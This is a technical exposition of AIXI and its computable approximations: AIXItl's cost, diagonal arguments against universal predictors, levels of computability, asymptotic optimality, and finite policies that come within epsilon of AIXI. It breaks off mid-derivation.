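1. Go through all strings of $l_P$ bits, where $l_P$ is a limit on the length of proofs. Keep every program for which one of these strings is a valid proof, in a fixed formal system, that the program never overrates itself.
2. Discard the programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. At each time step, run all the remaining programs on the history so far, each continuing from where it left off. If a program has no answer after $t$ computing steps, stop it and set its rating to 0.
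4. Take the action that comes with the highest rating, observe the percept and return to step 3.

AIXItl may follow one program at one step and another at the next. The history therefore has to include the actions AIXItl took, which may differ from those a particular candidate program would have chosen.

### The guarantee and its cost

Hutter's theorem covers every program that has at most $l$ bits, takes at most $t$ computing steps per time step, and has a proof of at most $l_P$ bits that its rating of itself never exceeds its expected reward. After every history, AIXItl's rating is at least as high as that of any such program. Hutter calls AIXItl "effectively more or equally intelligent" than these programs, but the term refers to the ratings, which are only lower bounds on expected reward.

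AIXItl takes time of order $t \cdot 2^l$ per action, because it runs up to about $2^l$ candidates for $t$ computing steps each. For $l = 20$, $2^l$ is 1,048,576, so if each candidate takes a microsecond, AIXItl needs about a second per action. For $l = 100$, $2^l$ is about $1.27 \times 10^{30}$, and each action takes about 40 million billion years at the same speed. Yet 100 bits hold only twelve characters of ordinary text. The Python rule for guessing the more common bit takes 36 characters, or 288 bits at eight bits per character, which makes $2^l$ about $5 \times 10^{86}$.

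AIXItl also runs a proof search once, at the start. This takes time of order $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$, and $l_P$ is normally much larger than $l$, since a proof about a program has to contain a description of it. With $l_P = 200$, the search takes about $6 \times 10^{64}$ steps. The program for AIXItl is itself very short, with a length of order $\log(l \cdot t \cdot l_P)$.

AIXItl is not the best program for a machine that allows $t$ computing steps per time step, because it needs a much faster machine than that. The programs it is compared with run on the slower machine. This resembles asymptotic bounded optimality with a speed-up factor $k$ of about $2^l$, and Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with such a program unless $k$ were enormous.

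On a fixed machine, raising the length limit $l$ leaves less running time for each candidate program. Suppose the machine can do a billion computing steps per time step. If $l$ is 20 bits, each candidate gets about 950 computing steps. Every additional bit halves that, and at 30 bits each candidate gets less than one. Hutter thinks it will almost certainly be very difficult to remove the factor $2^l$ without giving up universality. In a review nine years later, he still calls AIXItl computationally intractable.

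*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) describes a family of computable agents, based on AIXI, that don't limit program length. These agents can use languages in which every program terminates, such as typed lambda calculi, so they don't need to stop programs that run too long. However, no single language of this kind can express every computable function.

### Longer programs can be faster

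Hutter's decryption example shows why it makes sense to limit length and time together. The rule for decrypting a message from its public key has a short description, because a program can in principle compute the secret prime factors from the key. AIXI would therefore need little information to learn the rule. But computing the factors takes a very long time, so a short program that does this at every step would need a huge $t$. A longer program could store one of the two primes, which takes about 1,024 bits for a 2,048-bit key, and then decrypt quickly.

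Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, develops a theory of this trade-off, and compares its two limits with those of AIXItl. One limit is on work, meaning the computation a system does, and the other is on the length of the input it receives for the task. The work-bounded complexity of a result is the length of the shortest input that lets the system reach it within a given amount of work. In Sunehag's simplest example, a procedure has to find a particular string of $n$ bits and can only test candidates one at a time. If the input contains the first $\lambda$ bits of the string, the number of tests in the worst case is

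$$2^{n-\lambda}$$

For a 20-bit string, the procedure needs up to 1,048,576 tests if it has none of the bits, up to 1,024 if it has the first ten, and one if it has all 20. Each extra bit halves the maximum number of tests. A shorter length limit can therefore make a task look much harder than it is, if the agent has to search for the missing bits.

A fast program doesn't always have to be long, though. Sunehag describes a row of cells, each 0 or 1. In each round, every cell adds its right-hand neighbour's value to its own and keeps only the remainder after division by two. Computing one cell's state after 1,024 rounds by direct simulation takes 524,800 updates. But whenever the number of rounds is a power of two, the intermediate terms cancel, so it is enough to add the starting values of two cells 1,024 places apart. A program that uses this shortcut is about as short as the simulator,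 but the shortcut is hard to find and to prove correct.

### What AIXItl gives up by relying on proofs

AIXItl excludes programs that perform well but can't justify their actions. Sunehag mentions a neural network that learned from the values a chess engine's search assigned to moves, and that plays strongly without searching itself. To compete within AIXItl, such a program would have to give its moves a high rating and come with a proof that the rating is never too high. Hutter doubts that sufficiently complex policies can produce good actions without some process of justification, but concedes that there may not be enough time to turn this process into a reasonable estimate of expected reward.

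Some programs never overrate themselves, but either no proof of this exists or the shortest one is longer than $l_P$ bits. Raising $l_P$ would help only with the programs that have a proof. Legg later proved a related result for prediction, that no particular algorithm can be proved, in a given formal system, to be a predictor above a certain level of power.

Even among the admitted programs, AIXItl may not choose the best one. Suppose program A would earn an expected reward of 0.9 but can establish a rating of only 0.3 in the time it has, while program B would earn 0.5 and has a rating of 0.5. AIXItl follows B because B's rating is higher. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares ratings rather than expected rewards, so the theorem does not guarantee that AIXItl earns as much as the best program within its limits.

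Hutter also points out that a candidate may have to continue a plan that another candidate began, which is like taking over a chess game from a player with a different style. This probably matters little if the environment consists of separate episodes, such as one game after another.

These losses come from requiring certainty, and other approximations of AIXI relax that requirement. *A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning* (2010) replaces the proofs with statistical estimates, and the space available for the agent's model of the world sets the length limit. In his review, Hutter calls another agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, the most powerful systematic approximation at the time. It searches through possible futures, and it adapted to a diverse range of environments without prior knowledge of them. Neither approach offers AIXItl's guarantee, but that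 guarantee leaves out enough that giving it up is probably worthwhile.

### Finding the best program under a limit

Orseau and Ring say that the definition of their self-rewriting agent is uncomputable but that its solution is a computable agent. The definition picks out one program by comparing the values of all the candidates under a universal mixture, and no program can compute those values exactly. The solution is the program picked out, which fits in a fixed memory and takes a limited time at each step, so an ordinary computer can run it.

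The halting policy, cut off after 1,000 guesses, has the same feature. The correct guesses form a list of 1,000 bits, which a simple program can store and read out, so the policy is computable. There are $2^{1000}$ such programs, one for each possible list, and no general method can find the right one for every cut-off, because such a method would solve the halting problem. Leike and Hutter draw the same distinction for agents with a fixed lifetime. Since the optimal policy for any one lifetime is computable, they ask how hard it is to compute the function that maps each lifetime to its optimal policy.

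Under the universal mixture, a program's value can be approximated only from below. As the calculation continues, the lower bound on each program's value rises towards the true value, but no upper bound falls towards it. A program that currently looks mediocre may therefore still turn out to be the best, however long the calculation has run. AIXItl's ratings are lower bounds of this kind.

The search becomes possible when one can measure a program's performance. Russell and Subramanian give examples in which the designer knows the running time and quality of every procedure, and they also consider a designer who has to learn the procedures and their qualities from experience. If each learned procedure is within 0.02 of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is within 0.01 of the truth, the resulting program is within 0.04 of the bounded optimum in value.

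Sunehag gives a finite search that assumes much less about the candidates. It requires a finite set of training tasks, each with a test of correctness that always terminates, and an exhaustive method guaranteed to solve them eventually. The search runs every routine up to a length limit, alternating each one with the exhaustive method. The exhaustive method finishes the task even if the routine never halts, so the total computation is finite for every routine. The search keeps the routine that needs the least computation. Since one option is to use no routine at all, the result is never worse on the training tasks than the exhaustive method alone, but it may not help on any other task. The computation used for testing also counts, and it can cancel out the gain. If the only way to check the shortcut for the row of cells is to simulate the row, the shortcut saves nothing. Avoiding the simulation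 requires another way to justify the shortcut, such as a proof that it is correct.

This search also works without a fixed length limit if it penalizes length. Suppose the exhaustive method takes a million steps on all the training tasks together, and each symbol in a routine adds 1,000 steps to its total. A routine of more than 1,000 symbols can't beat the exhaustive method even if it does the tasks instantly, so the search can stop at that length. A length penalty would also have given a finite optimum in the earlier example, where a start with $n$ live cells has value $1 - 2^{-n}$. With a penalty of 0.01 per cell, the best start has six cells. The designer still has to choose the penalty, but doesn't need to know in advance how long a useful program might be.

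Sunehag applies the same accounting to work-bounded agents, which have a limited amount of computation to use on their goals. A work-bounded agent is a fixed system whose stored programs, data and learned parameters can change over time. It can work on the present task or on something that will make later tasks easier, and deciding between them takes work too. Comparing two plans means counting the work of building and maintaining whatever the agent stores, and the space this takes up at every stage. Suppose a table takes 500 units of work to build and 5 per task to maintain, and saves 30 units on each task. The agent breaks even after 20 tasks. If it expects fewer, it does better without the table, even if it has plenty of memory.

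## The unlimited ideal, which no finite program attains

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence takes no account of the resources an agent uses. *Universal Intelligence* quotes several definitions that do, such as Ray Kurzweil's, which describes intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter consider this addition "either superfluous, or wrong". If limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, every agent we could test already has them, and the definition need not mention them. If they are avoidable, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. People also don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just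 because its brain is smaller.

Efficiency still matters to Legg and Hutter, but as a separate quantity, the amount of intelligence per unit of computation. Leaving it out makes the definition very short. The score of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where $E$ contains every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1.

The score applies to simple programs as well as to ideal agents. One program might keep a table of the average reward after each observation and action. A program that also considers its previous actions can learn to alternate between two buttons when only switching buttons is rewarded, which the first program can't. A program that looks two steps ahead can learn to climb a playground slide. In Legg and Hutter's version, resting at the bottom for the first two steps gives rewards of 1/32 and then 1/64, while climbing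 gives nothing and then 1/4. Each of these programs should score higher than the one before. No agent can score higher than AIXI. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory behind AIXI to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately explain how to build an engine.

Nobody can compute the score exactly, but Legg and Hutter think a definition doesn't also have to be a test. They point to randomness as an example. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity, even though nobody can check for every possible regularity. If they instead defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passes all of them and counts as random. Legg and Hutter prefer to define the strongest concept and then look for better ways to approximate it, for instance by running an agent in a large sample of randomly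 generated environments.

This is a good defence of an unlimited measure, but it is less helpful for choosing which agent to build, because the agent with the highest score may not be a program.

### A sequence that defeats a given predictor

The difficulty already arises in pure prediction. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg asked whether any program could be as general as Solomonoff's predictor. Legg defines a predictor as a program that takes any finite string of bits and, after finitely many steps, outputs a guess at the next bit. There is no limit on how much time, memory or data it may use. It learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses, even if nobody can tell when it has made the last one.

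The rule of guessing the more common bit so far is such a predictor, and fits in three lines:

```
def guess(bits):
    ones = sum(bits)
    return 1 if 2*ones >= len(bits) else 0
```

We can construct a sequence on which this program is always wrong. Before the first bit there is a tie, so the program guesses 1, and we make the first bit 0. Now 0 is more common, so the program guesses 0, and we make the second bit 1. This restores the tie, so the same two steps repeat and produce the sequence 010101...

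Adding a line that recognises alternation does not fix the program. Suppose it now guesses that the pattern will continue whenever it has seen at least two bits and they have strictly alternated, and otherwise guesses the more common bit. The same procedure then gives 0110 followed by 01 repeated forever, and the repaired program is wrong at every step of this sequence too. Any further repair also has a sequence on which the program is always wrong.

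The procedure works for any predictor $p$. It runs $p$ on the bits so far, appends the opposite of $p$'s guess, and repeats. This takes only a few lines of code beyond $p$, so the sequence is computable and its description length is at most that of $p$ plus a constant. Arguments of this kind are called diagonal arguments.

Random guessing doesn't help the predictor much. If it outputs probabilities, the procedure can estimate them and append the less likely bit. Legg notes that the predictor then does no better than one that guesses completely at random. The argument doesn't apply to Solomonoff's predictor, but only because no program can compute that predictor, so no program can generate the sequence that would defeat it.

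### How long a powerful predictor has to be

The diagonal argument also gives a lower bound on a predictor's length. If the extra code takes 200 bits, a 5,000-bit predictor fails on some sequence with a description length of at most 5,200 bits. In general, a predictor that learns every sequence with a description length up to $n$ bits must have a description length of at least about $n$ bits.

A short predictor can still learn some complex sequences. For example, a trillion random bits followed by zeros forever has a description length of about a trillion bits, but the program "always guess 0" learns it, since all its errors come in the random part. Another short program can learn any sequence that repeats a fixed string, however long and irregular the string is. A long predictor is necessary only for learning *all* sequences up to a high complexity, or certain especially difficult ones.

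Legg also shows that about $n$ bits are enough. The obvious method is to run every program of at most $n$ bits and predict with one whose output matches the data. But some programs produce a few bits and then run forever without producing more, so waiting for all of them might never end.

The solution is to store a single number $h$, the number of programs of at most $n$ bits that produce output forever. After seeing $k$ bits, the predictor runs all programs of at most $n$ bits in parallel until $h$ of them have produced $k+1$ bits each. It then picks one whose first $k$ bits match the data and guesses that program's next bit. Suppose $h$ is 3, and a fourth program outputs five bits and then stops. Early on, the fourth may be among the first three to produce $k+1$ bits, and may cause some errors. But once the predictor needs more than five bits from each program, only the three that never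 stop can supply them. The predictor eventually stops making errors on any sequence that one of the $h$ programs generates.

For $n = 20$ there are 2,097,151 candidate programs. A list marking each one as endless or not would take about two million bits, but the count takes only about 30 in Legg's encoding, including the bits that mark where the number ends. In general the predictor needs $n + O(\log n)$ bits, where the second term grows only as fast as the number of digits in $n$. The shortest predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$ is therefore roughly $n$ bits long.

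Some single sequences also require a long predictor. Legg constructs one from a program that runs every predictor shorter than $n$ bits and copies the guess of whichever has made the fewest errors so far. The diagonal procedure then produces a sequence on which the copied guess is always wrong, so at every step a predictor with the fewest errors makes another error. Since there are only finitely many predictors, all their error counts grow without limit, and none of them learns the sequence. The sequence's complexity is still only about $n$ bits.

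A predictor needs to be long only to learn sequences that are too slow to compute in practice. Legg proves that one fixed, short predictor learns every sequence generated by a program that outputs the $k$-th bit within $2^k$ steps, for all large $k$. After seeing $k$ bits, the predictor runs all programs of up to $k$ bits for $2^{k+1}$ steps each, and uses the first one that fits the data. For $k = 100$, the limit of $2^k$ steps is about $10^{30}$, which would take some 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

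This does not remove the problem, because the short predictor is even slower than the sequences it learns. If a predictor has to answer within a second, the diagonal procedure can produce a sequence that defeats it at hardly more than a second per bit, since flipping a bit takes almost no time. Legg's lower bound therefore also holds for measures of complexity that count computing time, so a fast and short predictor still fails on some fast and simple sequence.

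### Predictors that nobody can prove to be powerful

The number $h$ exists for every $n$, but no program can compute it for every $n$. Proofs don't help beyond a certain complexity either. Suppose a program lists all the proofs in some formal system until it finds one showing that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to a million bits, then outputs that predictor. The code for checking proofs might take 5,000 bits, and the number one million takes only about 30 more. If the search succeeded, the program would describe the predictor in about 5,030 bits. But any predictor this powerful takes about a million bits to describe, so the search never succeeds if the formal system proves only true statements.

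This is a form of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine, Legg puts the threshold at a complexity on the order of 1,000 bits, the length of a short sentence. Powerful predictors exist beyond that threshold, but no one can prove that any particular program is one. Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. That seems right for predictors that have to learn *every* sequence up to some complexity, which is a demanding requirement. The theorem doesn't rule out proofs that a program learns a more limited class of sequences.

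### An environment that rewards the other action

Legg extends these results to agents, arguing that an agent has to predict which actions will lead to reward. There is also a direct argument. For any program that chooses actions, we can construct an environment that runs the same program on the same history. The environment gives a reward of 0 if the agent takes the action the program would take, and 1 otherwise. It is computable because the program is. The program's value there is 0, while the best possible value is 1.

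*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses this environment in one of its proofs. The environment shows that no program does well in every computable environment, but that alone doesn't show that AIXI has no program. AIXI only has to be best on average, and a program that fails in one environment might still be best on average if that environment has a small weight.

In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2017), Leike and Hutter close this gap with a slightly different environment. Suppose some program did compute AIXI's actions. In this environment, the reward is 0 as long as the agent acts as that program would. Once the agent does anything else, the reward is 1 at every step from then on. Like every computable environment, this one has some positive weight in the universal mixture, say one in a million.

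In this environment the program earns nothing. A universal mixture's forecast of an agent's own future reward becomes accurate in the long run, so the program's value in the mixture, given the history so far, falls towards 0 and eventually drops below one in a million. The environment's weight is still at least its initial value, because the environment gave probability 1 to everything that has happened. If this is the true environment, a different action would earn a reward of 1 forever, so taking that action is worth at least one in a million, which is more than the value of continuing as before. The program is therefore not optimal, which contradicts the assumption that it computes AIXI.

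The proof works for every reference machine. It also uses only histories that the program can reach, so it rules out even a finite program that has the highest possible value at the start. In the standard setting, where the agent is separate from its environment, Orseau and Ring's statement is correct if "unknown" means the universal mixture. The optimal policy has no finite program, although an infinitely long program could store an action for every possible history. Finite programs can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's value, so there is no best finite program either, unless something such as a length limit restricts the candidates.

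### How far AIXI is from being computable

Some uncomputable policies are much harder to approximate than others. In 2015, Leike and Hutter classified AIXI using the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how much they require beyond ordinary computation. Its two lowest levels differ in whether a program can know how good its approximation is. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) calls a number "estimable" if some program can approximate it to any precision chosen in advance. Not all limit-computable numbers are estimable.

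Higher levels require an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A halting oracle determines whether any given program stops on a particular input. It can't directly determine whether a program stops on all of its infinitely many inputs, which is a question for a higher level.

AIXI's level depends on how one defines value. The universal mixture includes environments that may stop producing percepts, because the program behind them can get stuck. Hutter's original formula effectively counted only rewards in histories that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and then the environment continues forever with no more reward. Under the original formula, the second action has the higher value. Leike and Hutter prefer a definition that counts every reward the agent receives, which gives the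 first action the higher value and also makes AIXI easier to approximate.

| Level | What computing the policy takes | Versions of AIXI for which this is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An ordinary program | No exactly optimal version |
| 2 | A program whose provisional answers eventually settle | ε-optimal, counting every reward |
| 3 | The same, with a halting oracle | Exactly optimal, counting every reward; ε-optimal, original formula |
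| 4 | The same, with an oracle for programs that use a halting oracle | Exactly optimal, original formula |

Exact optimality adds a level because of ties. Suppose two actions both have a value of exactly 0.5, but the successive estimates for one are 0.4, 0.55, 0.48, 0.51 and so on. The action that looks best may then keep changing forever. If the values differ, the estimates eventually show which is larger, but no finite number of estimates can confirm that two values are equal.

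If slightly suboptimal actions are acceptable, the program can keep its current choice until another action's estimated value is higher by some fixed margin. Because the estimates converge, it switches only finitely often. The permitted loss can also shrink over time at any computable rate, so Leike and Hutter don't consider the restriction to ε-optimal policies serious.

Leike and Hutter's theorems are somewhat narrower than their claim to show that AIXI is not limit-computable. With the original formula, they prove this only for certain reference machines. When every reward counts, they prove that exactly optimal AIXI is above level 1 and no higher than level 3, which leaves level 2 open. If only finitely many ties occurred, a program could store the right choice for each, and exact AIXI would be limit-computable as well.

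In some cases, no finite program is even ε-optimal. Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine that gives a weight of 1/2 to an environment with the following choice. After observations that encode a number $n$, one action gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if program number $n$ halts, and nothing if it doesn't. The better action is therefore ahead by $1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/4$. The rest of the mixture has a weight of 1/8 and can reduce this lead by at most 1/8, so any policy within 1/9 of optimal has to choose correctly for every $n$. A program that did this would solve the halting problem. This result uses the strict sense of ε-optimal, which applies after every history. Being nearly optimal only from the start is much easier.

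Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal of a perfect agent must be at least limit-computable, because otherwise a computer can't even approximate it and it is useless as a guide for research. ε-optimal AIXI meets this standard, but exact AIXI may not. The standard seems reasonable as a minimum, but it is weak because it doesn't limit how long the approximating program's provisional answers take to settle. If the program gets a fixed amount of time at each step and the agent acts on whatever answer it has by then, the result is an ordinary finite policy, and there is an environment in which that policy earns no reward.

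Genewein and colleagues note that some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computing power, although brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to improve steadily. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that being able to approximate values from below can help show that AIXItl converges, depending on the strength of its proof system.

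### Becoming optimal eventually

The highest average from the first step may be too much to ask. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that starts out ignorant but eventually behaves optimally in whichever environment it is in. They define two versions of this goal for the class of all deterministic computable environments. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class, the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the average of that gap over time shrinks to zero. The weak version allows infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as the fraction of steps on which the agent makes them shrinks to zero.

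No policy of any length meets the strong version if the discount is computable. Suppose an agent can go up, which always pays 1/2, or down, which pays nothing. To be strongly optimal here, it must eventually stop making long runs of down moves. Now suppose a second environment is the same, except that after some late date, a long enough run of down moves unlocks a reward of 1 for every further down move. The run has to cover a quarter of the remaining discount weight, which takes 29 steps if each step counts for 0.99 times as much as the one before. By then the agent has stopped making such runs, so it never finds out which environment it is in. It gets a value of at most 1/2 when it could have had at least 3/4.

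The weak version lets the agent keep exploring, but no deterministic program can meet it. The environment that rewards whichever action the program doesn't take keeps its value at 0 forever. Lattimore and Hutter leave open whether a program with access to random numbers could succeed, though they think it unlikely. Legg's argument about probabilistic predictors supports their doubt. If a program randomises between two actions with computable probabilities, an environment can reward only the less likely one, so the program earns no more than about half of the available reward.

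An uncomputable policy can succeed under geometric discounting. Lattimore and Hutter describe one that uses a fixed list of computable environments and usually follows the best policy for the first one that fits the history so far. At step $k$, it also starts a burst of random actions with probability $1/k$, and the burst lasts about $\log k$ steps. On average, the bursts take up fewer than 200 of the first million steps, so they reduce reward very little. But they keep occurring and getting longer, so the policy eventually discovers any important error in its model. No program can run this policy, because no program can always find the first environment on the list that fits the history.

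"Eventually" can mean a very long time. The proof relies on bursts long enough to cover nearly all of the remaining discount weight. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, covering 99% of the weight takes 44 steps. With natural logarithms, the bursts reach that length only after about $10^{19}$ steps.

For more far-sighted agents, even an infinitely long policy may not be enough. Suppose the weight of step $k$ is $1/(k(k+1))$. At step 1,000, the next thousand steps matter as much as everything after them. A reward might be available only to an agent that explores for a thousand steps in a row starting at step 1,000, or for a million steps starting at step one million. An agent that keeps making such long explorations spends a substantial fraction of its life on them, but one that stops may miss the reward. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no policy is even weakly asymptotically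 optimal under this discount.

AIXI doesn't meet the weak version either. Hutter had conjectured that it did, but Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments. So the policy with the highest average value doesn't eventually become optimal in every environment. Eventual optimality isn't clearly the better goal, though. An agent that walks into a trap it can't escape counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better from inside the trap.

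Leike and Hutter later found a weakly asymptotically optimal agent that is limit-computable. It is based on Lattimore's agent BayesExp, which explores when its expected information gain exceeds a threshold and otherwise maximises reward. Leike and Hutter replace BayesExp's exactly optimal policies with nearly optimal ones, which brings the agent down to level 2. The agent works in all computable environments, including random ones, if its planning horizon grows slowly enough compared with its age. It still isn't a finite policy, because its provisional answers can take arbitrarily long to settle.

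Lattimore and Hutter don't think these results are as bad for artificial intelligence as they may seem. The environment that defeats a program is roughly as complex as the program and is designed specifically to defeat it. They expect the world is generally not like this. However, they warn that if the environment is itself a learning agent, the result could be an arms race in which both sides grow more complex without limit.

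## Nearly best policies are always finite

The proof that no finite program computes AIXI depends on a difference in value that may be tiny. In the example above, the program passes up an action worth one part in a million, and it may do so only after millions of steps, when the discount has made the remaining rewards almost worthless. So the proof doesn't show that a finite program has to lose much value. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter prove that for any ε above zero, some finite program has a value within ε of AIXI's. When agent and environment are separate and value is measured from the start, only exact optimality can require an infinite policy.

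### Two policies that agree for k steps

The proof starts with a lemma that Leike and Hutter credit to Tor Lattimore. Suppose two policies take the same actions for the first $k$ steps, whatever percepts arrive. Let $\Gamma_{k+1} = \gamma_{k+1} + \gamma_{k+2} + \ldots$ be the discount weight left after step $k$, and let $\Gamma$ be the total weight, as before. Then in every environment $\nu$,

$$\left|V_\nu^{\pi_1} - V_\nu^{\pi_2}\right| \le \frac{\Gamma_{k+1}}{\Gamma}$$

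To see why, split the value of a policy into two parts:

$$V_\nu^{\pi} = \frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_\nu^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{k}\gamma_t r_t\right] + \frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_\nu^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=k+1}^{\infty}\gamma_t r_t\right]$$

During the first $k$ steps, the two policies lead to the same histories with the same probabilities, so the first part is the same for both. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, so the second part lies between 0 and $\Gamma_{k+1}/\Gamma$ for either policy. The second parts therefore differ by at most $\Gamma_{k+1}/\Gamma$.

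The lemma doesn't require the environment to be computable. No one can improve the bound without knowing more about the environment. If an environment gives no reward for the first $k$ steps, and after that gives a reward of 1 for one action and 0 for the other, two policies that first differ after step $k$ can differ in value by exactly $\Gamma_{k+1}/\Gamma$.

To prove the theorem, we start with any policy, computable or not, and choose $k$ so large that $\Gamma_{k+1}/\Gamma$ is below ε, which is possible because the weights have a finite sum. The new policy follows a table of what the old policy does in the first $k$ steps, then repeats one fixed action forever. The table is finite, so a program can contain it, and by the lemma the new policy's value is within ε of the old one's. For AIXI, this means that an agent can score well on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure "simply by memorizing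 what AIXI would do for the first k steps".

Leike and Hutter state the theorem for all policies, good and bad. Computable policies can come arbitrarily close to any policy's score. However, there can be gaps between the lowest and highest scores that no policy's score falls in. For example, if the mixture gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment where the first action leads to a reward of 1 forever or 0 forever, every deterministic policy scores above 0.999 or below 0.001.

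Randomised policies can fill this gap, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the theorem to them. A randomised policy can also be infinite in a second way, because each of its probabilities may have infinitely many digits. The thesis therefore rounds the probabilities before putting them in the table. With a discount of 0.9, two actions and a table for 51 steps, rounding each probability to 13 binary digits changes the value by at most 0.0031.

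### How large the table is

Suppose there are two actions and two percepts, and ε is 0.01. As in the bit-guessing game, each row need only list the percepts so far, so the table has

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \cdots + 2^{k-1} = 2^k - 1$$

rows, each containing one bit for the action. Under geometric discounting with a factor of $\gamma$, the share of the weight left after $k$ steps is $\gamma^k$. For a factor of 0.5, six steps leave 0.0156 and seven leave 0.0078, so $k$ is 7.

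| Discount | Steps to copy | Rows in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 0.5 per step | 7 | 127 |
| Factor of 0.9 per step | 44 | about $1.8 \times 10^{13}$ |
| Weight of step $t$ is $1/(t(t+1))$ | 100 | about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Factor of 0.99 per step | 459 | about $1.5 \times 10^{138}$ |

The table for 0.9 takes up about 2.2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. The table for 0.99 has far more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. With ten percepts instead of two, the table for 0.9 grows to about $10^{43}$ rows.

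### A fixed lifetime

If only rewards from the agent's first $m$ steps count, no discount weight is left after step $m$, and the lemma's bound is zero. Policies that agree for $m$ steps then have the same value, so a table of AIXI's first $m$ steps is exactly optimal. Leike and Hutter can therefore say that the optimal policy for a fixed lifetime fits into finitely many bits.

The optimal policy may be much shorter than its table, depending on the reference machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* describes a machine on which every policy is optimal for a lifetime of $m$ steps. Each program for this machine begins with $m$ extra bits, and the machine swaps the agent's two actions at step $t$ only if the $t$-th of these bits is 1. It then runs the rest of the program as an ordinary machine would. In the universal mixture, the machine runs random programs, so every pattern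 of swaps is equally likely and the agent's choices don't affect the percepts it can expect. A policy as short as "always take the first action" is therefore optimal.

Leike and Hutter admit that this machine is unnatural, since even its shortest program has more than $m$ bits, but they show that the machine can also be biased the other way, towards any chosen policy. About half the weight goes to an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows the chosen policy, and gives no further reward once it deviates. Over a fixed lifetime, the weights can be set so that the chosen policy is the only optimal one. If that policy is a table of random bits, no program much shorter than the table would reproduce it on the original machine. Without a fixed lifetime, the same construction can make any computable policy nearly optimal, including one that does nothing. Being within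 0.01 of the best therefore means little if the reference machine is unreasonable.

### A much shorter program

The table proves that a finite policy exists, but it is much longer than necessary. A policy can instead store one number about the universal mixture and use it to compute the table itself. Neither Leike and Hutter nor Legg gives this construction, but it adapts a trick from Legg's predictor, which stores a similar number, the count of programs that produce output forever.

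A program can approximate the mixture from below. It runs all the programs of the reference machine in parallel, trying each on every string of actions. Whenever a program of $n$ bits outputs a string of percepts when given a string of actions, the estimate for that pair of strings goes up by $2^{-n}$. The estimates never exceed the true probabilities and approach them over time, but the program can't compute the remaining gap.

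Knowing the total of the probabilities solves this problem. For example, suppose an agent acts only once, choosing between actions A and B, and receives a reward of 0 or 1. For each action, the probabilities of the two rewards add up to less than 1 because some programs never output a reward.

| | True probability | Early estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, reward 1 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
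| A, reward 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| B, reward 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| B, reward 0 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Total | 1.55 | 1.18 | 1.50 |

A looks better on the early estimates. Suppose the program contains the number 1.5, which is guaranteed to be at most 0.05 below the true total. The program therefore keeps waiting when the estimates total only 1.18. Once they reach 1.5, the four entries together are missing at most 0.05. The true probability of a reward is then at most 0.34 for A and at least 0.38 for B, so B is better.

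The same method works for many steps. Take a discount of 0.9 again, and allow about half of the permitted loss of 0.01 for ignoring the distant future and half for errors in the estimates. Since $0.9^{51}$ is about 0.0046, a horizon of 51 steps is enough. The program now needs an estimate for every string of up to 51 actions together with every string of equally many percepts, about $6.8 \times 10^{30}$ pairs. Their total is much smaller. For any one string of actions, the probabilities of the possible percept strings add up to at most 1, and there are $2^t$ strings of $t$ actions, so the total is at most

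$$2 + 4 + \cdots + 2^{51} = 2^{52} - 2$$

The whole-number part of the total therefore fits in 52 bits. Five more bits for the fraction are enough to store the largest multiple of 1/32 below the total, for 57 bits in all. The stored number must be strictly below the total because the estimates may approach the total forever without reaching it, and a program that waited for them to reach it would never act.

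Once the estimates add up to the stored number, the program stops refining them, finds the policy with the highest estimated value over the first 51 steps, and follows it. After step 51 it always takes the same action. If someone restarts the program at a later step, it repeats the calculation and gets the same policy.

How much can this policy lose? The estimates fall short by at most 1/32 in total. A shortfall in one probability reduces the estimated value by at most a tenth as much, since no reward exceeds 1 and even the first step has only a tenth of the total discount weight. The estimated value of any policy over 51 steps is therefore too low by at most 0.0032, and never too high. Write $V$ for the true value in the mixture, $V_{51}$ for the part of it that comes from the first 51 steps, and $\tilde V_{51}$ for the program's estimate of that part. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy found and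 $\pi^*$ is AIXI, then

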